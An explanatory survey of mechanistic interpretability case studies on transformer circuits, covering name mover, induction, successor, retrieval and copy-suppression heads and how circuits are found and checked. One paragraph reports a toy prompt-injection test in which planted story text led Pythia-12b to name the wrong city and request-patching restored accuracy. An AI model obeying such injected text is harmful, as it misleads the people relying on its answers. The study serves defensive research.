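# Recurring Mechanisms in Language Model Circuits, and What the Case Studies Taught

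## What a circuit case study is

In a circuit case study, researchers take one narrow behaviour of one language model, find the parts of the model that produce it, and work out what each part does. Typical examples are finishing a sentence with the right person's name and picking a plausible end year for a war. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

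According to *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), interpretability researchers mostly studied single features or neurons before 2022. Then a few groups tried to explain a whole behaviour, from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. The best known of these early studies is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Similar parts kept turning up in later case studies.

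### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the sentence above, "Mary" should get a higher logit than "John".

The models in these case studies are all transformers. A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in, so the stream is a running sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream itself does no processing, but any layer can use information that earlier layers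 added to it. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the last position into logits.

Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and the MLP processes information within one position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

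A head does two things that Elhage and colleagues showed to be separable. It determines where to look: at each position the head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one, and gives more attention weight to the positions that match best. It also determines what to copy from there. Leaving out some normalisation, the head's output at position i is

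h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention weight from i to j, and the fixed matrix W_O W_V sets what the head reads and writes. Queries and keys affect only A. So a head can look at "John" and write something quite different from "John" into the stream: where the name stood, say, or a vector that lowers the name's logit.

An MLP operates only on the residual stream at its own position. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern there and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response. An MLP can use information from earlier in the sentence only if an attention head has already moved it to that position.

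The outputs of all heads and MLPs go into one sum, so the final logits also split, apart from a last rescaling, into a contribution from each of them. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used this on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and about 5,200 heads and MLPs. On multiple-choice questions, 45 of those components supplied 80% of the direct contribution towards the correct answer letter. Case studies depend on this sparseness, because there would be little hope of describing the components one by one if they all mattered equally.

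### From a behaviour to a circuit

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. The whole model is a graph G whose nodes are components, here attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit C is a small part of that graph that researchers hypothesise is responsible for one behaviour, and experiments can support that hypothesis more or less well.

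Researchers start a case study by choosing a behaviour. It helps if the model performs the behaviour well, the answer is a single token, and there is an obvious wrong answer to compare with. Completing the Mary and John sentence, a task called indirect object identification (IOI), has all three properties. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

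The researchers then write a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots, and generate prompts from it. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and filled them from short lists of names, places and objects. Every filler is one token long, which keeps the positions aligned across prompts. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. It had to exclude years such as 1700 because GPT-2 reads them as one token instead of two. Templates make the experiments tractable, but researchers disagree about whether the model uses the same circuits when the prompts are reworded.

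Next, researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version that differs, as far as possible, only in the information that settles the answer. For IOI, Wang and colleagues swapped the names for three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no answer is right. For the war sentence, the start year becomes 1701. Much of a model's computation on a sentence, such as detecting that the text is English or that a name should come next, is unrelated to the behaviour under study. That computation runs the same way on both prompts, so comparing them cancels it out. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore partly determines which circuit a study will find. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats this choice as part of the definition of the task.

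The researchers then intervene on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They used averages over the three-name prompts instead. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually the corrupted partner. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what a component sends along one route. For example, researchers can corrupt what MLP 10 adds directly to the logits while MLP 11 still receives MLP 10's original output.

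Most studies measure an intervention's effect by the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Changes that raise both logits equally don't affect it. The average difference on IOI is 3.56. In a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. A head was helping if patching it lowers the difference, and was working against the right answer if patching it raises the difference. Researchers usually work backwards, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on until they reach the prompt.

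Patching can miss heads that matter. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Inserting the heads' clean outputs into the corrupted run, one at a time, would reveal both. But this method misses heads that are needed together, because restoring only one of them has no effect.

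The last step is to interpret what each head does. Researchers look at which tokens the head attends to, and multiply its output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. They may also test the head on text unlike the template. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran some of their heads on repeated sequences of random tokens to check that the heads detected repetition.

### Checking a circuit

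The standard check is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour is left. Rai and colleagues use the formula

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, m(G) is its value for the full model, m(C) is its value when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) is its value when everything is ablated. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.9 for the circuit alone, and 0.5 when everything is ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. The score can fall below 0, and it can exceed 1 when the circuit omits components that lower the full model's logit difference.

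Published faithfulness scores are less comparable than they look because papers calculate them differently. The IOI circuit "achieves 87%" of the model's performance, which is the ratio of 3.10 to 3.56 with no baseline subtracted. The greater-than circuit recovers 89.5% on a measure based on probabilities. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.96 for arithmetic, using the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift the score significantly. Larger circuits also generally score higher, so *MIB* measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and computes the area under the resulting curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses the same method to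 compare search methods.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be an incomplete explanation. Wang and colleagues described a model with two identical circuits working in parallel, either of which suffices. Finding just one would give perfect faithfulness but only half the explanation. They therefore added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model when the same parts are removed from both, and minimal if every component in it contributes to the behavior. The IOI circuit met the minimality criterion, although some heads contributed little. The completeness results were mixed. Random removals revealed no problem, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. A stripped-down circuit also came within 0.1 of the full model's score,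 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

Rai and colleagues ran an automated circuit search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an equal mix of arithmetic prompts and prompts about which object is in which box. The circuit found on arithmetic alone had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box prompts, and the circuit found on box prompts alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two mechanisms look quite distinct. Yet the search on the mixture returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box prompts. High faithfulness is therefore good evidence that a circuit contains the important parts, but much weaker evidence that those parts form one mechanism.

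The search that Rai and colleagues ran uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time is slow. An older method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once. It subtracts an edge's activation on the clean prompt from its activation on the corrupted one, then multiplies the result by the gradient, which is how fast the model's error changes as the receiving component's input changes. But a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, and it can be zero on the clean prompt even when a full swap would change the answer. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, and five were enough. The program then builds a circuit from the high-scoring edges and measures its faithfulness.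 EAP-IG worked as well as or better than the older method on all six tasks tested. On IOI, however, when scored by logit difference, the faithfulness of its circuits levelled off near 0.6, while circuits found by actual patching quickly passed 0.8. The program also returns only a list of edges, so people still have to work out what the edges do.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found amounts to this procedure: list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. The groups work as follows on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", listed roughly in the order information flows.

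- Duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) look from the second "John" back to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went".
- Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) use that copied information to look from the second "John" to "went", which gives another signal that "John" has occurred before, and where.
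- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10), or inhibition heads for short, bring the signal to the final "to" and make later heads attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0), or mover heads, look from "to" at "Mary" and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) also look at names, but lower their logits.
- Backup name mover heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9) matter little until someone ablates the name movers, and then take over much of their job.

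The count of 26 heads depends partly on judgment. Wang and colleagues included the eight backup heads using an effect-size threshold that they call arbitrary, and they describe three of the duplicate token and induction heads as "fuzzy" versions of their type. The account also leaves out the MLPs, and the study does not explain what they contribute. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the behaviour.

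### The main case studies and four tests of generality

Later studies examined other behaviours, sometimes in much larger models. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 medium a short list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. A study of Python docstrings, the notes that describe what a function does, used a four-layer model with no MLPs. The table lists these alongside the studies already introduced. Its last column lists motifs, which are kinds of component or arrangement that recur in circuits for different behaviours.

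| Case study | Behaviour | Model | Motifs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 2022 (Wang and colleagues) | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | Mover, inhibition, negative and backup heads; duplicate token and induction heads |
| Greater-than, 2023 (Hanna, Liu and Variengien) | Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | Heads that carry the start year to the end of the prompt; MLP neurons whose effects add up to the comparison |
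| Docstrings, 2023 | Give the next argument name in a Python docstring | Four-layer, attention-only model | Mover heads; induction and previous token heads |
| Colored Objects, 2023 (Merullo and colleagues) | Give the colour of an object listed earlier | GPT-2 medium | Mover heads; duplicate token and induction heads; "content gatherer" heads that collect what the question asks about |
| Multiple choice, 2023 (Lieberum and colleagues) | Give the letter of the correct answer | Chinchilla 70B | Heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it; suspected backup behaviour |
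| Arithmetic, 2024 (Nikankin and colleagues) | Complete sums such as "226 − 68 =" | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | A few heads that move the numbers; many MLP neurons that act as separate rough rules |

The resemblances suggest that the motifs are general, but they could easily come from choosing six studies for their tractability. Merullo and colleagues point out that if a model handled every task differently, having a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. So it matters how general a motif is, and there are four ways to find out.

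Researchers can look for a motif across tasks, checking whether the heads that copy names also copy colours or whether each task has its own heads. They can look across models, since a mechanism found only in GPT-2 small might be an accident of how OpenAI trained it. They can change the wording and see whether the circuit found on one sentence frame still explains the same behaviour when the sentence is longer or in the passive. They can also try a different method, such as another kind of ablation, an automated search, or learned features in place of heads and neurons, because a motif that appears under only one method may reflect the method more than the model.

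## Heads that find the answer and copy it to the output

Often the answer to a question is already in the prompt, and the model only has to find the right token and raise its score at the output. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads do this for IOI. Similar heads in most of the other case studies copy colours, argument names or answer letters.

### How a mover head picks a token

A mover head does its work at the last position, which in the Mary and John sentence is the final "to". Earlier heads have by then added information to the residual stream there about which token to pick. That information shapes the mover's query. Softmax turns the match scores between the query and the keys into attention weights, and the head adds the following amount to the logit of a token t:

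Σ_j A_j · (u_t · W_O W_V x_j)

Here A_j is the attention weight on position j, x_j is the residual stream there, and u_t is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score t. In a mover head, the bracketed term is large when t is the token at position j and small for other tokens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Mary" and "John" each get a match score of 3, counting the two occurrences of "John" as one position, and that all the other words together count as much as one position with a score of 2. Since e^3 ≈ 20.1 and e^2 ≈ 7.4, each name gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.42 of the attention. If full attention to a name would raise its logit by 5, the head adds about 2.1 to each name's logit, which doesn't help the model choose between them.

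If the inhibition heads change the query so that John's match score falls to 1, Mary's share of the attention rises to 0.67 and John's falls to 0.09. The name mover head then adds about 3.3 to Mary's logit and 0.45 to John's, a difference of 2.9, which by itself would make "Mary" about 18 times as probable as "John". The real name movers give an average of 0.59 of their attention to the right name, according to Wang and colleagues.

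The attention weights alone determine which name the head copies. It would copy "John" just as readily if it attended to that name instead, so explaining which name the model outputs requires explaining the head's query and keys.

### Two tests for a mover

Attention to the right name doesn't prove that a head copies it, so Wang and colleagues ran two tests on the heads they suspected. The first compared each head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81.

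The second test measures whether the head copies names in general. The researchers took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_O W_V matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. They then checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of 1,000 samples for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test in 98% of samples when the sign of their output was reversed.

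Neither test shows that the model depends on the head, because that requires an intervention. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads in three models solely because they attended much more to the right name than to the wrong one. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating the top five lowered accuracy on IOI by 18 percentage points, compared with about half a point for random heads in the same layers. In Pythia 1B, ablating the top five raised accuracy by 7 points, even though one of them attended about 20 times as much to the right name as to the wrong one. Xu concludes that these Pythia heads only correlate with the behaviour.

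That conclusion may be too strong. Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small also does little harm, because backup heads take over. And in Xu's results, ablating Pythia's inhibition-like heads lowered performance by 33 points, while ablating them together with the mover-like heads lowered it by 53, so the mover-like heads probably contribute. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, against 99.3% in the original study, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the model gave the right answer 79.7% of the time, so the prompts or the scoring must differ. Still, Xu is right that an attention pattern alone is weak evidence that a head is a mover.

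### Induction heads, and what IOI does with them

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head predicts [B]. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head can complete "Harry Pot" with "ter".

When a prompt contains [A][B] and later [A] again, an induction head predicts [B]. It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which copies information into the residual stream at the first [B], recording that the preceding token was [A]. At the second [A], the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to [B] and raises its logit. Induction heads can repeat almost any sequence this way, including one that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they also play a major part in in-context learning more generally, meaning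 a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

In the IOI sentence, [A] is "John" and [B] is "went". Induction heads would normally promote "went" after the second "John". The IOI circuit instead uses the match they find to signal that the name is repeated and where it appeared earlier.

Wang and colleagues tested which of these facts matters by replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had the names in different places, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the inhibition heads directly. When they had different names in the same places, the effect was less than 8% of that drop. So these heads mostly pass on a location and hardly anything about which name is there. The location seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference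 as long as the two occurrences of "John" stayed the same distance apart.

A model can solve IOI more directly. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained small models only on this task, and one with a single layer and two heads solved it perfectly. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, where induction heads are useful for many other things, which may be why they appear in its IOI circuit.

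More recent models depend on induction heads too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting artificial token sequences whose rules they could learn only from the prompt. Ablating the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but got much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

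The category has also become less clearly defined. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy text token by token from "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word and matter for translation. When a prompt contains worked examples, other heads attend much as induction heads would but carry forward the task. For example, given a few pairs of countries and capitals, heads that *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attend to the capitals and transmit something like "give the capital". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that these heads are distinct from induction heads, though the two kinds are correlated. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, some of the task-carrying heads don't attend the way induction heads do, which helps to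 tell the two kinds apart.

### Argument movers in the docstring circuit

The docstring circuit steers its mover heads towards the right name, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI steer the mover heads away from a wrong one. Suppose a Python function has the arguments "load, size, files", and its docstring has so far described "load" and "size". After the next ":param", the model should write "files".

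Two earlier heads carry information about "size" forward through the function's definition, first to the comma after "size" and then to "files", which marks "files" as the argument that follows "size". An induction head at the final position, the last ":param", attends to the previous docstring line and copies "size" from it. The final position and the position of "files" now both hold information about "size", and two argument mover heads, 3.0 and 3.6, use this match to attend to "files" and copy it as the answer.

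The movers attend to every argument in the definition, and only about twice as much to the right one. On prompts with extra arguments added to rule out simpler strategies, such as counting lines, the full model gave the right name 56% of the time. A circuit of eight heads was right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. One of the eight, head 1.4, acts as a rough previous token head in the definition and as the induction head in the docstring. So labels like "induction head" describe what a head does at a particular place in a particular kind of text.

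### Successor heads write the next item

A head can also attend to a token and write something systematically related to it. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) describes heads that attend to "Monday" and promote "Tuesday", or attend to "first" and promote "second".

Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads closely resembles the copying test. They pass a token through the model's embedding and first MLP, multiply by the head's W_O W_V matrix, and convert the result to logits. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head is one that succeeds on more than half of the tokens in a test set covering eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

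One matrix can handle both months and numbers because the model represents them partly the same way. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activity into a few features at a time, and found ten features that track a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "second", "twelve" and "February". A simple classifier trained only on numerals to identify this digit was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

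Editing the features changes what the head writes. When the researchers removed the 5 feature from "fifth" and added the 7 feature, the head's highest-ranked ordinal became "eighth". The same edit failed for days and letters. It also worked badly when the new digit was lower than the old one, because successor heads favour all later items over earlier ones. The ten features don't explain this bias.

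These heads have other uses in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues looked at where the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B improved the model's predictions across 128 random passages. Succession accounted for about 38% of the improvement. The head also helped the model predict acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", choose items that came later in a sequence but not immediately next, and occasionally do plain copying.

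### Reading the request, then fetching the answer

The case studies so far suggest that the model generally determines what to look for before looking for it. Variengien and Winsor (2023) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* by building 15 retrieval tasks from six domains, including translation, factual recall, Python type hints and questions about stories. Each prompt contains a context, such as a story, and a request, such as "What is the city of the story?"

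The experiment takes two prompts with different contexts and different requests. Say the first asks for the city in one story, and the second asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers run the model on the second prompt, but at one layer they replace the residual stream at the last position with the stream from the first prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the result depends on the layer:

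- Before layer 13, the swap changes nothing and the model answers "Bob".
- Around layers 15 and 16, the model answers "Paris", although nobody asked about a city in this prompt.
- After layer 27, the model gives the city from the first story.

In the middle layers, the last position holds the request but not yet the answer. The later layers apply the transplanted request to whatever story the prompt contains. Variengien and Winsor call the transplant request-patching.

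They tried the swap on 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, and kept only the 106 model-task pairs where the unpatched model was at least 70% accurate. In 98 of them, the patched model gave the recombined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives the right answer. The swap worked even between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with it after, so the stream must represent the question's meaning, not just its wording or position.

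The main exception was the simple pattern-completion task in large models. The researchers guess that large models have enough heads to do both steps of such an easy task several times over in the same layers, which would leave no clean boundary between the steps at which to patch.

Request-patching also worked against a toy version of prompt injection, in which text inside a document takes over a model's behaviour. Variengien and Winsor added text to stories that made Pythia-12b name the wrong city, cutting its accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the request from one clean prompt brought accuracy back to 97.5%. The test used one type of question and a few hand-made distractors.

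The results are much less consistent at the level of single heads. In Pythia-2.8b, only 18% of the components that contributed most to the answer were the same from one prompt to another. Repeating the measurement on a single prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so noise explains little of the difference. Some heads retrieved only one particular city, such as head 22.9 for "Cusco" and head 20.3 for "Valencia". A researcher who had used only stories set in Cusco might well have concluded that head 22.9 retrieves any city. The evidence therefore supports the division into request and retrieval much better than it supports the idea that a fixed group of heads does the retrieving.

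### Retrieval heads in long prompts

Work on newer models mostly studies copying under the name "retrieval heads", a term that *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced. To find these heads, researchers hide a short answer, the "needle", in a long text of irrelevant passages and ask the model a question that the needle answers. Under the scoring described in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head gets credit each time the model produces a token of the needle while that head's strongest attention is on the same token in the text. Heads that do this often enough count as retrieval heads.

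Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). Yet *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the 50 strongest cut performance by up to half on tasks that require step-by-step reasoning. An induction head responds to a repeated token, whereas *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a retrieval head as fetching the passage that answers a question, possibly from far away in the text.

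That makes them look a lot like movers, but the usual test is weaker than the two for name movers because it records only where a head attends, not what it writes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the masking experiments. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test can also miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, since those heads needn't attend to the exact word the model is about to produce.

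*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracked the heads' scores while models generated text and also found that different heads retrieve at different moments. Choosing heads according to the model's current state gave better retrieval than using a fixed list of the heads that score best on average. This fits well with the city-specific heads in Pythia.

### Pointers in place of tokens

A mover head needs information that identifies its target, and this can be the target's position, as with the position signal in IOI. In the multiple-choice study of Chinchilla, the heads that fetch the answer letter also find it largely by its place in the list. Yao and Prakash explain that the model first selects the right option, then fetches its letter.

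Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how far models can rely on such addresses. They gave models lists like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what one of the people loves. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models look up the position of the right clause and read the answer from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that models might also search for the clause that contains the person in the question (the lexical mechanism) or already hold a pointer to the answer itself (the reflexive mechanism).

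To tell the three apart, they patched the last position with activations from a second prompt, in which the pairs are rearranged. The second prompt asks about Ann, who is second in its list and loves pie. If the patch carries a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to pie, the model should answer "pie". Without a patch, the answer is "tea", because the original question is about Tim.

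The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, the position signal was blurred, so the model often chose a neighbouring item. Position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour there, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a combination of the three mechanisms matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

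The pointer to the answer is necessary because attention heads can only read from the current and earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", no head can copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim", so when the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find Tim by searching for a position marked with tea. It has to attend to "tea" first, copy a pointer to Tim from there, and use that pointer to attend to "Tim".

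These results complicate the account of mover heads more than they contradict it, since the last step is still to find a token and copy it. But they show that a case study on short templates could easily find the positional mechanism and miss the others, because with only two or three clauses, position is nearly always enough to identify the right token.

### When there is nothing to copy

Heads can't copy an answer that isn't in the prompt. One of Variengien and Winsor's tasks asks "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", and the model has to supply "America" from what it learned in training. Request-patching still works on factual recall, where it changes which fact the model gives about the same person or country. So the pattern of processing the request first and then finding the answer is more general than the mover motif. The greater-than circuit also needs more than copying. Attention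 heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, but MLP neurons do the comparison.

MLPs contribute even when the answer can be copied from the prompt. On prompts that asked for the season of a story, Variengien and Winsor forced every attention head in Pythia-2.8b to attend to the story as it would if the question were about the main character's name. The model gave the name a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 under request-patching, so attention alone did not determine the answer. The heads contributed about as much as they normally would, but the late MLPs contributed much less. Variengien and Winsor speculate that these MLPs still had access to the original question and counteracted an answer that didn't fit it, but they didn't test this.

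## Heads that suppress a wrong or repeated answer

A circuit can suppress a wrong answer in two ways. Inhibition heads make later mover heads attend less to the wrong answer, so the mover heads copy less of it. Negative heads instead lower a token's logit directly.

Inhibition heads are easy to confuse with heads that directly lower a name's logit. In a description of the IOI circuit that appears in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 wrote that the inhibition heads "actively suppress" the logit of the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, they instead act on the name movers' queries, and the heads that do lower a name's logit mostly lower the correct name's.

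### How inhibition heads steer the movers

In the Mary and John sentence, the four inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. They copy information from there into the name movers' queries at the final "to". When Wang and colleagues corrupted this route for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The copied information could mean "avoid John" or "avoid the name in second place". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched only the inhibition heads' outputs into the original run. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats "John", but the name now first appears in first place instead of second. Patching from this sentence therefore keeps the name signal and reverses the position signal. Patching from a sentence with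 two random names in the original positions keeps the position signal and makes the name signal irrelevant. The table gives the average logit difference for every combination.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These six numbers are close to 2.31P + 0.99N, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself. If only the position signal is reversed, the model ranks "John" above the other name, even though the name signal still marks "John" as the one to avoid.

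Both signals depend on a name being repeated, so repeating both names might mislead the model. Wang and colleagues tested this, for example by adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. When both names were repeated, the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary".

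Wang and colleagues didn't determine why the inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The mechanism seems to extend beyond names, since Merullo and colleagues improved GPT-2 medium's answers on Colored Objects by switching on inhibition heads that were otherwise mostly inactive.

### Copy suppression step by step

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, were harder to explain. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes, but within the IOI circuit the two heads seem only to work against the right answer.

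McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general job for it. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and war". At the word "and", the head works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers come to predict "love" as the next token, because it has already appeared in the phrase.
2. That prediction is now part of the residual stream at "and", and it shapes the head's query. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
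3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" more likely.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that without the head, GPT-2 small completes the phrase as "love and love". Its data also include "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", where the model would otherwise have repeated "Adobe".

A copy-suppressing head is much like a mover with the sign of its output reversed, but the two also differ in what determines their attention. The name movers in IOI attend to a name because earlier heads have marked the other name as repeated, whereas head 10.7 attends to a token because the model is already about to output it.

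### Testing head 10.7 on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues looked first at what the head writes. For each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, they calculated how every logit would change if the head attended only to that token:

W_U · W_O W_V · E

Here E holds the tokens' embeddings after the first MLP, and W_U is the unembedding. Each column of the result corresponds to one attended token, and its diagonal entry gives the head's effect on that token's own logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of", "the" and "that".

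A similar calculation tests where the head attends. The researchers replaced the query's input with a token's unembedding vector, which imitates a residual stream that predicts that token, and compared the resulting query with the keys of all tokens. In 95.7% of cases, the best match was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query came from a token's embedding instead of a prediction of it. This suggests that the head wasn't simply matching identical tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

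Both calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: the model was already predicting a token that appeared in the context, the head attended strongly to that token, and the token was among the ten that the head lowered most.

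To estimate how much of the head's behaviour the account covers, they removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. Then they calculated

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from their normal values. D_kept is the shift when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the shift when the researchers ablate the head's whole direct effect on the output. If the shifts were 0.023 and 0.1, for example, the share would be 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

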